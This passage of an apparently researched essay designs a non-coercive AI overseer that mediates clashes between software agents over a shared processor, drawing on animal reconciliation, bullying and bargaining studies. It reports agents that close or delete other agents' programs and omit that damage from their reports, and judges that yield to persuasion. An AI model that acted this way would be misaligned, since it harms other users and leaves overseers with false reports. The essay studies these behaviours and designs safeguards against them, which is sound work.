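Suppose the cost agent wants to discharge a battery at 0.3 megawatts and the reserve agent wants to charge it at 0.3, written as −0.3. The first average is 0. In the next round, the cost agent moves to 0.2 and the reserve agent moves further, to −0.1. A plain average would now be 0.05, which would reward the cost agent for conceding less. The weights are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the new average is (1.5 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1)/4.5 = 0, and the reserve agent loses nothing by conceding more.

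In the results, 1 is the best possible outcome for an agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Even split of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat an even split because the agents found a trade. The cost agent cared more about the batteries than about the diesel generators, so it gave up most of the diesel power while the reserve agent let the batteries discharge a little. Hale and Gratch's mediators looked for the same kind of trade.

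Direct negotiation produced the best combined result, but its outcomes varied widely between trials. The researchers found that outcomes became more consistent and fairer, but less efficient, as the process became more structured. The averages don't show greater fairness, since the gap between the two agents is widest with the mediator. Direct negotiation may have favoured different agents in different trials, and those advantages would partly cancel out in the average.

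This test of mediation involved some enforcement power. The published instructions for the cost agent included a warning that if the talks failed within ten rounds, "you will not be considered in the future". The fixed procedure could also impose its last average if the agents did not agree. All the trials covered the same hour on one simulated grid, and both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even so, the mediator's mediocre result is a reason to let A and B talk directly first. The overseer can offer to help if they stop making concessions, or if one of them keeps getting the worse deal.

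### Making peace on someone else's behalf

A and B may agree on who gets the processor tonight and still be unwilling to share it next week. After a fight between primates, the victim may similarly avoid the aggressor for fear of another attack. Sometimes a third animal can make peace with the victim on the aggressor's behalf.

Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2007), in *Kin-mediated reconciliation substitutes for direct reconciliation in female baboons*, used recorded calls to test whether an aggressor's relative can reconcile her with her victim. They waited until one female had threatened another, then played the victim a friendly grunt from one of the aggressor's relatives. Over the next hour, the victim was more likely to tolerate having the aggressor and that relative nearby than if she had heard a dominant female from another family. She did not become more tolerant of the aggressor's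 other relatives. Since the researchers chose which grunt to play, this is good evidence that the call itself made the difference.

Wittig and Boesch (2010), in *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents*, found a similar pattern among wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire. After 164 of 876 conflicts, the first thing that happened to one of the opponents was a friendly approach by a bystander. The researchers counted two chimpanzees as good friends if they shared food and supported each other in fights. If a good friend of the victim approached the aggressor, the opponents were more likely to be friendly in their next encounter.

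Wittig and Boesch also measured how long former opponents took to have friendly contact again. The interval was close to normal only if the bystander was a good friend of the opponent it had not approached, and was significantly longer with any other bystander. Just 15 adults took part as bystanders, and the researchers only observed these encounters, so good friends may have stepped in when peace was already likely.

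In both species, peace depended on the go-between's tie to one of the opponents. An overseer's independence makes it a better mediator, but may make it less effective as a stand-in for an opponent. If B has closed A's program, A's owner may find an assurance from B's user more convincing than one from the overseer. Another of that user's agents could also give the assurance, if it is allowed to make promises for the user.

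### What repair means between agents

Restoring A's lost work should come first, because a friendly message won't bring it back. The overseer can't restart A's program, but B may still have the access it used to close the program. The overseer can ask B to restart it from its last saved state, then check that the service is responding and list the requests that failed while it was down. If some of the work can't be recovered, the overseer can suggest compensation, since the agents in *From Apology to Action* cooperated more reliably after a payment than after words alone.

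B also has to tell A's owner which command it ran, when, and what the command affected, and tell its own user that the task caused damage. Agents in *ClashBench* often left this information out of their reports. The overseer can draft an account from the logs and ask B to correct it before sending it to both people.

The agents' notes may also need correcting. If B's notes still describe A's program as abandoned, the next copy of B could close it again. If A's notes record only that B attacks without warning, the next copy of A might strike first, much as Chen's models took sides after reading a history of favouritism. The overseer can propose a short entry for both sets of notes that gives the cause of the clash, the repair and the new arrangement. The overseer should leave the original logs unchanged, since they may later show that B keeps making the same "mistake".

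### A mediation over the processor

Suppose that A is using 60 of the processor's 80 gigabytes and B needs 40 for eight hours. B has just failed to start its job and has not yet touched A's program. The record of a successful mediation might read:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19:50 | The overseer writes to both agents: "I can't block or punish either of you. Would you like help sharing this processor?" Both accept. |
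| 19:51 | They agree to leave each other's programs alone until 20:15. The overseer promises not to pass on anything they tell it in confidence. |
| 19:52 | A explains that it is answering live requests. B explains that its user wants a trained model tonight. The overseer repeats both accounts, and the agents confirm them. |
| 19:54 | The overseer asks B what the model is for. B asks its user, who needs it for a meeting at nine in the morning. A says in private that it could manage with 40 gigabytes after 22:00, and lets the overseer tell B. |
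| 19:57 | The overseer offers two packages. B can wait and run the full job from 22:00 to 06:00. Or it can start now in the 20 free gigabytes, using smaller batches at half speed, and switch to the full job at 22:00. In both cases, B's user pays A's owner $2 for each hour of borrowed memory. |
| 20:00 | Both agents prefer the second package, which should finish at 05:00 and cost $14. A's owner and B's user approve it, and both agents save the terms in their notes. |
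| 22:00 | A releases 20 gigabytes and B starts the full job. The overseer checks that both programs are running. |
| 02:10 | B's saved files fill a disk that A also uses, and A's program stops. The overseer tells B, which pauses its job, moves the files and restarts A's program. |
| 02:16 | A's service is answering again, and B resumes training. The overseer finds 40 failed requests in the logs and drafts an account of the failure. B confirms it and sends it to A's owner and its own user. |
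| 02:20 | Both agents add the same note: B's files filled the shared disk by accident, B restored the service, and B will check for free space before its next job. |
| 05:06 | B finishes and releases the memory. |
| A week later | The overseer checks whether B's jobs have interrupted A's service again and asks both agents whether they want to keep the arrangement. |

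## Protecting the target

Mediation requires both agents to take part. If agent B ignores the overseer and is about to close agent A's program, the overseer can still try to reduce what A and its users lose. Some protective acts, such as saving a copy of A's work, help regardless of what B thinks of the overseer, while others, such as standing beside the victim, help only if the attacker has a reason to respect or fear the protector. Most of the evidence from animals and people concerns protectors who rely on their presence, but an overseer's presence may have very little effect on an attacking agent.

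### When the protector is weaker than the attacker

A family of orangutans at Dortmund Zoo shows how much a defender's strength can matter. In *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, Kopp and Liebal (2018) report watching the group of six for 157.5 hours and seeing the adult male force copulation, or try to, 16 times. Each time, a relative of the female attacked him, usually combining acts such as moving between them, pulling, hitting and biting. The mother intervened twice for her older daughter and stopped him both times. When the mother was the target, one or both of her daughters, aged about four and seven, tried to help but never succeeded.

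Non-coercive interventions worked in the group's other conflicts. Bystanders stepped in 25 times, 17 times without aggression, and every attempt but one, by the older daughter, ended the attack. Many of these conflicts were milder, and dominant animals did most of the intervening, so we can't tell from the study whether a weak animal could have stopped a determined attacker without aggression. An overseer will probably succeed more often when B has little to lose by waiting.

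Rhesus macaques also seem to choose fights in which they have the advantage. Beisner and McCowan recorded 5,485 interventions in seven large groups. Animals that supported an unrelated, weaker fighter clearly outranked the opponent in more than 80% of cases, and the opponent rarely retaliated.

### Comfort after an attack

A third party can also help after the first attack, when the aggressor may return. Palagi, Leone and colleagues studied this in a zoo colony of geladas, grass-eating monkeys that live in close-knit units (*High-Ranking Geladas Protect and Comfort Others After Conflicts*, 2018). They observed victims for five minutes after a conflict and again the next day, collecting 671 such pairs of observations. Bystanders approached victims more often than usual only in the first minute after a conflict, typically to play briefly, touch or embrace them, or smack their lips at them.

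If nobody approached and the opponents didn't reconcile, victims faced more attacks than usual for four minutes. After a friendly contact, new attacks were no more common than usual, and victims scratched themselves, a sign of anxiety, less than usual. Earlier studies that Palagi and colleagues cite found that friendly contact with the victim also prevents further attacks among Tonkean macaques, but not among mandrills, which have a stricter hierarchy.

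High-ranking geladas comforted victims more often, but rank accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Palagi and colleagues suggest that contact from high-ranking animals also protects best. But their analysis compared how often animals of different ranks approached victims, not how well their contact protected them. Bystanders may also have preferred victims who were in less danger.

The contact could have prevented attacks in at least two ways. The aggressor may have stayed away because a powerful animal was sitting with the victim, which wouldn't help an overseer without enforcement power. Or a calmer victim may have done less to provoke another attack, and an overseer might achieve something similar. For example, suppose B closes A's program and a watchdog restarts it at once, taking back the memory and crashing B's job. B will probably close the program again. The overseer could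 suggest that A restart it in the 40 gigabytes that B isn't using.

Among chimpanzees, the victim's own friends do most of the comforting. Romero and de Waal (2010), in *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Consolation*, analysed 1,102 conflicts in two groups near Atlanta to test three explanations:

- If comfort reduces the victim's stress, the victim's friends should offer it most.
- If it repairs the relationship between the opponents, the aggressor's friends should.
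- If it keeps the victim from taking out its anger on bystanders, the victim's usual targets should.

The odds that a victim's friend would offer comfort were 2.7 times those for an aggressor's friend, and the victim's usual targets were no more likely than others to offer it. This supports the first explanation, though Romero and de Waal didn't measure stress. They cite two earlier chimpanzee studies that did, only one of which found that comfort reduced stress.

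Wittig and Boesch linked peace between opponents to approaches by the other side's friends, so different third parties may be suited to helping a victim recover and to restoring its relationship with the attacker. On the server, A's owner knows which data matter most and which users can't wait, so the overseer may help A most by contacting its owner quickly.

### Pupils who defend their classmates

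Children who defend a bullied classmate usually have no authority over the bully. For *Naturalistic Observations of Peer Interventions in Bullying* (2001), Hawkins, Pepler and Craig filmed the playgrounds of two Toronto schools for 125 hours, with microphones on some of the children. Other children were present in 88% of the bullying episodes and stepped in during 19%. Of the 58 interventions the researchers analysed, 57% stopped the bullying within ten seconds, 26% failed, and 17% had an outcome they couldn't judge. Peaceful interventions worked about as often as aggressive ones, which is encouraging for an overseer without enforcement power, although the sample was too small to detect a modest difference.

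Ten seconds is a short time, and later research gives less reason for optimism. *The role of defenders' and victims' popularity in the effectiveness of defending* (Richters, van Zalk and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,450 pupils in 93 Finnish classes through a school year. About seven in ten bullied pupils could name a classmate who had defended them. Having more defenders did not predict less bullying later, regardless of how popular the defenders were. The statistical model worked in only 44 of the classes, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

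Programmes that encourage pupils to defend each other have also had disappointing results. Richters and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which anti-bullying programmes with this element had smaller effects, on average, than programmes without it. They also cite a study in which bullying declined over the year for victims without a support group of classmates, but not for victims with one. Schools may have set up support groups for the most persistent cases, so this doesn't prove that the groups did harm. The results may also be weak because programmes often tell pupils to step in without teaching them how.

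Defending does not seem especially dangerous for the defender. *Defending Behavior and Victimization* reports no link between defending others and being bullied, whether pupils comforted the victim, stood up to the bully or told an adult. *Defending is a Balancing Act*, however, calls the evidence on this risk limited and mixed.

After an overseer talks B out of closing A's program at eight o'clock, B may try again at nine. If A has saved its work by then, it will lose less if the overseer fails to persuade B a second time.

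### What makes an attacker care about a witness

Peace Brigades International and similar organisations send unarmed volunteers to accompany people under threat, such as human rights activists. The volunteers can make an attack have worse consequences for the attacker by publicising it and alerting governments the attacker's superiors don't want to offend, but they can't stop a gunman. Many volunteers are foreigners, because harming a foreign citizen usually causes more trouble for the attacker than harming a local one.

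It is hard to measure how well accompaniment works, since nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened, but the reasoning behind it is simple. Suppose B gains g by seizing the processor, news of the seizure has a probability r of reaching somebody who minds, and this person's reaction would cause B a loss of c. The prospect of exposure is enough to deter B if r × c is greater than g.

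In the processor payoffs, B gains 1 by seizing from a respectful neighbour. Suppose that an angry user would reduce B's payoff by 2. Agents often leave the harm they did out of their reports, so without a witness the chance that anyone finds out might be only 30%. B's expected loss is then 0.6, so it seizes. If the overseer's record raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is 1.8, and B does better by holding back.

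This works only if B knows about the record before it acts and cannot erase it, and if the record reaches someone whose reaction matters to B. An armed group that nobody can trace or put under pressure has little to fear from a foreign volunteer, and an agent whose user only wants the job finished may have little to fear from an overseer. It is also uncertain whether language models weigh a user's later displeasure in this way. Tewolde and colleagues found that showing agents each other's past behaviour increased cooperation only modestly.

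Volunteers are harder to discredit or expel if they obey local law and stay out of the activists' political work. For the same reason, the overseer's record should cover A's conduct as well as B's and go to both owners after every clash.

### What an overseer can do for the target

In the examples so far, third parties protect the target by warning, witnessing, standing near, helping it withdraw and repairing damage. When the target is a software agent, a third party can also save a copy of its work, which was not an option in the gelada and activist examples.

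| Protective act | What the overseer does for A | What it needs | Does it help if B ignores the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells A and its owner that the processor may soon be in demand | A way to reach the owner at any hour | Yes, if it arrives in time |
| Witnessing | Keeps a record and tells B about it in advance | Permission to read the logs, and storage that B can't alter | Not during the clash, but the record helps with repairs |
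| Standing near | Posts a notice beside A's program naming its owner and the number of people using it | The owner's consent to publish these details | No |
| Saving a copy | Asks A to save its work, or copies it | Nothing extra if A does it, otherwise the owner's consent, access to the files and storage | Yes |
| Helping A withdraw | Offers A another place to run | The owner's consent, and a login and budget on the other machine | Yes |
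| Repairing damage | Helps restart A from the last copy | The owner's help, or a login that the owner lends | Yes, provided B doesn't close A again |

The notice takes little effort to send and may give B new information. But agents in *ClashBench* often broke tasks that a lock or reservation protected, so a notice alone probably wouldn't stop most of them. It might work better than a lock because it includes who would be harmed and whom to ask.

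The overseer should ask A's owner for consent well before any clash, since B may need only a second to close A's program. The owner might refuse to let the overseer copy files that contain users' private messages. Copying a running program's memory usually requires administrator access, which would also let the overseer do things it has promised not to do. Asking A to save its own work is safer than copying its memory.

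Moving A can cause damage too. If the old copy keeps running after the new one starts, both may answer the same request or charge the same customer. A's owner therefore has to decide when the new copy takes over, and the overseer should check that only one is active.

### How much a warning is worth

A program that expects no warning has to save its work regularly, and saving takes time. Suppose that the incumbent is a long calculation, that each save takes s minutes, that it saves every T minutes, and that another agent closes it once every M minutes on average. When that happens, it loses on average half of the work since the last save. If restarting takes no time, the share of its time that it loses is roughly:

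s/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when T = √(2sM). If a save takes one minute and interruptions come every 200 minutes, the program should save every 20 minutes. It then loses 10% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work.

If the overseer always gives a minute's warning, the program needs to save only when warned and loses just 0.5% of its time. If the overseer gives timely warning of only half the interruptions, the program still has to save every 28 minutes or so and loses about 7%. Occasional warnings therefore help much less than reliable ones. Each false alarm also wastes another minute.

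The wording of the warning also matters. If the overseer tells A that B is about to attack, A may close B's job first, even if B intended no harm. The message could simply read, "Another job may need this processor soon. Please save your work now." A can save its work without knowing which agent is waiting.

### Protection and access limits

An operator who took away B's power to close other users' programs could protect A better than an overseer can. Xie and colleagues recommend such limits, along with snapshots (saved copies of a system's state) and agreed procedures for handing over a resource.

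Access limits are still enforcement when someone other than the overseer sets them, because they prevent B from taking the processor even if it insists. With a snapshot, B can still take the processor, but doing so causes less harm. The overseer can recommend access limits to the operator and provide records showing why they are needed, but it becomes coercive if it imposes them itself.

Storage is a harder case. The overseer might keep a copy of A's work in its own account, which B can't open. This prevents B from deleting the copy, but B never had a claim to that account. The leopard-skin chief did much the same when he sheltered a killer in his home. Changing the permissions on a shared folder so that B could no longer write to it would be different, because B could write to it before.

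### Whether protection takes sides

B could reasonably object that an overseer that helps A is no longer neutral. Taking the victim's side can also escalate the conflict. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment with play groups of seven- and nine-year-old boys in which hostility rose when group members sided with the victim and fell when they sided with the aggressor. An overseer could also limit conflict on a server by helping the more aggressive agent, but this would harm A's users.

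Among the rhesus macaques, the effect of a third party's support may depend on whom it supports. Severe aggression was less common in groups where animals more often successfully supported unrelated fighters in clashes among three or more. Beisner and McCowan's model predicts almost two thirds less severe aggression in the group with the most such support than in the group with the least. Keepers also had to remove fewer animals from groups with more successful support for unrelated underdogs. But severe aggression was more common where animals more often successfully supported their relatives in fights between two. Some of these links may be due to chance, because there were only seven groups and many types of intervention to compare. Helpful interventions may also simply be easier in calm groups.

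Sharing an owner with A would be an overseer's equivalent of kinship. An operator should therefore choose an overseer with no such tie and have it protect whichever agent is under attack, including B if A attacks next time. B will accept this more easily if it has seen the overseer save B's work before.

The overseer can also protect A's work without defending A's claim to the processor. A may have no good reason to hold all 60 gigabytes, and a warning that helps it keep the memory would favour whichever agent arrived first. If the overseer instead helps A save its work and move to another machine, B gets the memory it wants and A's users keep their service.

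### Whether protection emboldens

Protection may encourage the protected agent to take risks. An animal with strong relatives nearby, for example, may pick fights it would otherwise avoid. When rhesus macaques supported a relative in a fight between two animals, the relative had started the fight against a stronger animal 62% of the time. When they supported a weaker relative, whether or not it had started the fight, the opponent hit back 45.5% of the time, compared with about 8% when they supported an unrelated weaker animal.

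The same could happen on the server. Suppose that giving up the processor would delay A by three hours, but if A refuses, there is a 50% chance that B closes A's program and destroys ten hours of work. A expects to lose five hours by refusing, so it gives way. If a saved copy reduces the damage to four hours, A expects to lose only two hours by refusing and has a reason to stay. The overseer can restore the incentive to move by finding A another machine that it can switch to in one hour. This is a good reason to offer the copy and the new machine together, especially since a settlement can also be harder to broker when fights are less destructive.

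Protection may also embolden the attacker, because B may think it harmless to close a program that has a backup. In some of Xie and colleagues' cases, agents described what they did to the incumbent as routine or reversible. One found another program's files at the path it needed, wrote "Let me remove it and try again" and deleted them. The researchers think apparent reversibility can make interference easier to justify, but they base this on individual cases and don't estimate how often it happens.

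Even so, if a backup copy reduces the damage from ten hours to four, A is worse off only if takeovers become more than two and a half times as frequent. That couldn't happen in *ClashBench*'s conflicts, where the takeover rate was already 44.5%. It could happen on a server where takeovers are rare, so the operator should count them before and after introducing backups.

Richters and colleagues list three ways defending a pupil might backfire. The victim may feel less able to stand up to the bully, the bully may retaliate, and other pupils may notice that the victim is an easy target. Similarly, A might stop saving its own work because it expects the overseer to do so, or a public warning might show other agents which programs are easy to displace. The overseer can avoid some of this by warning A privately and asking it to keep making its own copies.

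The orangutans provide a little evidence against the worry. In winter, a steel mesh divided the group, so an animal could reach through, hit another and pull back before the victim could retaliate. Kopp and Liebal found no sign that the mesh encouraged attacks in general, though six animals are too few to be sure.

Protection can also be meant to make the protected party bolder. Volunteers accompany activists partly so that the activists dare to hold meetings they would otherwise have cancelled. If A's owner has a right to the processor tonight, nothing is lost if A no longer gives way to B out of fear. The overseer still shouldn't give B the impression that an attack would be harmless. It needn't mention the copy unless B asks, and then it should explain what the copy won't save, such as the requests that fail while A is down.

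## Keeping the trust of both sides without being used

An overseer that can't force agents to do anything needs them to believe it. Its warning helps agent A only if A saves its work, and its tip about an idle processor helps only if agent B moves to it. Both agents have reasons to doubt the overseer, because it might exaggerate to prevent a fight or the other agent might have won it over.

### Why a peacemaker has reason to exaggerate

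Kydd (2003) uses a bargaining model in *Which Side Are You On?* to argue that a mediator who cares only about peace can be harder to believe than one who takes sides. In an example scaled from Kydd's illustrative figures, A and B share ten hours of processor time a night. A has six and could offer B more, but it doesn't know whether B would fight over the current split. In a fight, A would have a 40% chance of winning all ten hours, but it would lose the equivalent of three hours by fighting, whether or not it won.

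B would lose between zero and four hours by fighting, with every amount equally likely. It expects to get six hours from a fight before subtracting this loss, so it would rather fight than accept four hours if the loss is below two. The overseer has found a clue in B's logs about whether the loss is below two, and such clues are right 60% of the time.

If A believes the overseer, its best offer leaves it 5 hours when it hears that B will probably give way, and about 4.2 when it hears that B will probably fight. The risk of a fight is then:

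| What the clue suggests | Overseer says B will probably give way | Overseer says B will probably fight |
|---|---|---|
| B will probably give way | 20% | 3% |
| B will probably fight | 30% | 5% |

The alarming message lowers the risk in both rows, so an overseer that only wants to prevent fights will always send it. A can work this out, so it will ignore the message even when it is true.

An overseer has a reason to be honest only if it also cares how much A gives away. Suppose a fight harms the overseer as much as it harms A. The overseer will tell the truth in both cases only if it values each hour A keeps between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as A does. If it values those hours less, it exaggerates the danger, and if it values them more, it plays the danger down to keep A from conceding. An overseer that shared A's interests exactly would be honest with A, but B would have little reason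 to trust it.

Honest advice may also prevent fewer fights than Kydd suggests. With these figures, 12.5% of disputes end in a fight whether A gets honest advice or none. The advice only shifts A's concessions to the disputes where they are needed, which leaves A slightly better off. If B could lose as much as six hours by fighting, A would concede less without advice, and honest advice would reduce fights from 25% to about 22%.

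### Biased mediators and well-informed ones

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's General Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, Russia, which was closer to Serbia, told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

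These cases suggest that people discount warnings from their opponent's friends. We can learn little from them about neutral mediators, because neither mediator was neutral. NATO was already bombing Serbia, so Milosevic also had other evidence of its resolve.

The statistical evidence is mixed too. Kydd cites a study by Regan in which conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones. In another, by Gelpi, states that had started a crisis did worse if the mediator was their ally, which fits the idea that allies can talk each other into concessions. But many of those mediators were great powers that could also reward and punish. By contrast, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, draw on other studies of mediator bias to stress the need for impartiality.

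Fey and Ramsay object in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that Kydd's mediator already knows something about B that A doesn't. If the mediator has to learn from B how much fighting would harm B, no amount of bias helps. B will exaggerate its readiness to fight to any mediator that A believes, just as it would to A. B can safely be honest with a mediator that A doesn't believe, but then the information has no effect. When Fey and Ramsay reanalysed a set of disputes between states, mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

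One example of a well-informed mediator is Robert Gates, who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He shared American intelligence and the results of war games with both governments, and told both that a war would do them no good.

An overseer's outside source is the logs, and it can often attach the relevant lines for A to check, so A doesn't have to trust the overseer. Kydd's problem remains for anything A can't check, such as what B intends to do next. People often follow a go-between's message regardless of what the sender stands to gain, but an agent that calculates more strictly may not. For warnings A can't check, A's owner could give it its own adviser, which would read the same logs and tell A whether the warning is plausible. Kydd concedes that the mediator in the model, who speaks to only one side, looks much like an adviser.

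### Picking a fight to get a mediator

Mediation, like badly timed offers, can reward aggression. Suppose B has no claim to the processor tonight, but the overseer settles every clash by proposing an equal split. B can then gain five hours by starting a clash. The overseer can remove this incentive by basing its proposals on what each agent was entitled to before the clash.

Agents may also build up their strength in advance. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies this by extending the model in which each side is secretly strong or weak. Before the dispute, each side decides whether to spend resources on becoming strong. The paper also cites evidence from Kuperman that the prospect of humanitarian military intervention has emboldened weak groups to provoke much stronger opponents.

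In the earlier figures, a fight leaves eight of ten hours, and a strong agent gets 80% of them against a weak one. An agent becomes strong by installing a watchdog that restarts its job, which uses up 0.9 hours. Without any talks, a watchdog gains an agent 1.4 hours against a weak opponent (6.4 instead of 5) but only 0.4 against a strong one (4 instead of 3.6). If half of all agents have a watchdog, the average gain is 0.9 hours, exactly what the watchdog uses up, so no agent has a reason to change. Fights happen when two strong agents meet, which is a quarter of the time.

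Suppose direct talks let one in ten pairs of strong agents settle on an equal split. A strong agent then loses less when it meets a strong opponent, so the watchdog is now worth 0.5 hours instead of 0.4. More agents install one, until 56% have it. The talks settle some disputes between strong agents but create more than they settle, so the share of disputes that end in a fight rises to 28%.

| | Agents with a watchdog | Disputes that end in a fight | Hours left out of ten |
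|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 8.6 |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% | 8.4 |
| Best confidential mediator | 44% | 17% | 8.9 |

The last column subtracts both the damage from fights and the cost of the watchdogs.

The mediator does better because the blurring rule, which sometimes hides an agent's weakness, lets weak agents earn more than they would without a mediator, while strong ones earn on average only what they could get by fighting. The mediator doesn't have to aim at discouraging watchdogs, because the rule that prevents the most fights among existing agents also gives them the least reason to arm. *Mediation and Strategic Militarization* (2012), an earlier draft of the paper, found that even an institution able to enforce its settlements could do no better if the disputants were free to stay away.

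With these figures, Meirowitz and colleagues' proof that direct talks backfire applies only in a narrow range, when a watchdog takes between about 0.82 and 0.99 hours. The mediator's advantage also depends on strong agents accepting equal splits, which the students at Columbia often refused. An operator should therefore count how many agents install watchdogs after mediation begins. If the number rises, the overseer is probably rewarding strength.

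### How evenly language models treat two sides

Hale and Gratch warn that biases learned from human writing could keep an AI mediator from being neutral. Most of the evidence comes from language models judging which of two answers is better. An overseer makes similar choices when it decides whose account of a clash to believe and whose proposal to present first, though it doesn't give verdicts.

AI judges may favour models related to their own. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged each other's answers 9,312 times. The researchers measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's difference was also 7.6, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to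 8.4. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would be misleading, because one family may simply write better answers. By that measure, Qwen looked 16 points biased and Yi looked unbiased.

Familiar wording seems to be part of the reason the judges preferred text from their own family. They could predict that text more easily, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for this, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference. Still, if A runs on the same model as the overseer, its messages may seem more convincing than B's because of their style.

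The models in that study are old, and results from other studies vary. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was harder on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference. An operator therefore has to test the particular overseer it plans to use for bias.

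The order of the answers can influence a judge more than model family does. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of pairs they changed their choice when the order was reversed. Random error alone can't explain that, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge contradicted itself in 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected if it picked the first answer about 88% of the time regardless of content.

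Speaking first also helps in debates. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the AI agent that opened the discussion won more often than chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges reached the right answer 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. On a server, the agent that complains first could gain the same advantage. The overseer can guard against this by drafting its proposal twice, once with each agent's account first, and finding out why the drafts differ before it sends anything.

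### When an agent argues back

An overseer that starts out fair may still give way to the more persistent agent. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on judgments such as whether a text was toxic. The judges changed their verdicts 2% to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to it. Depending on the model, they did so 25% to 71% of the time under scripted objections, and 62% to 91% of the time against another model that adapted its arguments over ten turns.

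Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted objections moved away from it, as did 70% of those under adaptive persuasion. Verdicts changed so often partly because the researchers had picked difficult cases. In one comparison, the share of verdicts changed by scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower on ordinary cases, but adaptive persuasion worked just as often.

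Newer models may resist pressure better. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites recent tests in which models yielded less than their predecessors, but it also describes an agent for screening sales leads that nearly always accepted the claims of a salesperson with a stake in the outcome, even when the company's records contradicted them. Telling an overseer to resist pressure may not be enough. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), instructions that made a judge more or less accommodating hardly changed the accuracy of the debates it judged.

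An operator can't detect this weakness by asking the overseer the same question twice. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge in Meta's study when nobody objected, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. Agreement among the nine judges before anyone argued with them better predicted whether a verdict would hold (an average correlation of 0.59) than one judge's consistency with itself did (0.42). The overseer could put a disputed fact to several models before either agent comments on it. If the models disagree, the overseer should tell both agents that the fact is uncertain.

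Models may be poor at leaving a question open. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that chose a side even though the evidence conflicted and their instructions allowed them to report the conflict. Most of these judges had usually listed evidence for the other side just before choosing. An auditor can check for this fault by comparing the evidence in the overseer's notes with the summary it sends to the agents.

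Some agents may try to manipulate the overseer, but the operator can limit what they would gain. The overseer should treat everything a disputing agent writes as a claim to check, never as an instruction, and neither agent should be able to change the procedure or the overseer's budget during a session.

### What to keep secret and what to record

A won't admit that it could manage with 40 gigabytes unless it trusts the overseer not to tell B. In some disputes, a mediator that keeps such secrets can prevent more fights than open talks can. But secrecy also makes the overseer harder to check. If it tells each agent that the other is about to give in, neither will know that the other was told the same thing, but a person who can read both conversations will.

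The overseer can keep what the agents say in confidence out of the record that goes to both owners, and store it where only an auditor who works for neither owner can read it. Publishing everything after a week would be a poor substitute, because some secrets would still be sensitive. Revealing a deadline that had passed would not harm A, but B could still exploit the news that A had no watchdog.

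The auditor can read a random sample of sessions, but a small sample can miss a rare fault. If the overseer misleads an agent in 2% of sessions, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. If a separate program runs the withdrawal lottery, it can seal the result before the session so that the auditor can check whether the overseer obeyed it.

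Agents may say less when they know that an auditor exists. Their owners may worry less if the auditor reports only whether the overseer followed its procedure and deletes the confidential record after a fixed time. Before either agent confides anything, the overseer should explain who can read what and which information won't stay confidential, such as a plan to destroy somebody's data.

An overseer that talks to B alone for long enough could also start treating B's story as fact. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, models playing lawyers sometimes adopted a client's version of events and used their legal knowledge to support it instead of checking it. One remedy is to have separate copies of the overseer talk to A and B, while a third copy drafts proposals from the logs and from whatever each agent has allowed it to use. The third copy never reads B's arguments in full,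 so B has less opportunity to persuade it.

### Safeguards and signs that they are failing

None of these safeguards guarantees neutrality, so the operator needs to know in advance what failure would look like.

| Safeguard | Reason | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Declare who runs and pays for the overseer, and any tie to A or B | The agents can discount its advice where its interests are at stake | Proposals change when the operator replays a dispute with the owners' names swapped |
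| Publish the procedure, including who speaks first and when the overseer withdraws | Neither agent can bargain for special treatment | The record shows extra proposals or unexplained withdrawals, mostly to the benefit of one side |
| Give each agent a separate confidential channel | Agents can be candid, and one agent's arguments don't colour the other's conversation | B's next demand matches exactly the limit that A gave in private |
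| Use a model from a different family than A's or B's | It removes one source of favouritism | Replacing the overseer with a model from a third company consistently shifts settlements towards the same agent |
| Don't reward the overseer for the number of settlements | A reward for peace at any price is also a reward for exaggeration | The overseer tells A that B will fight even when its own notes say that B probably won't |

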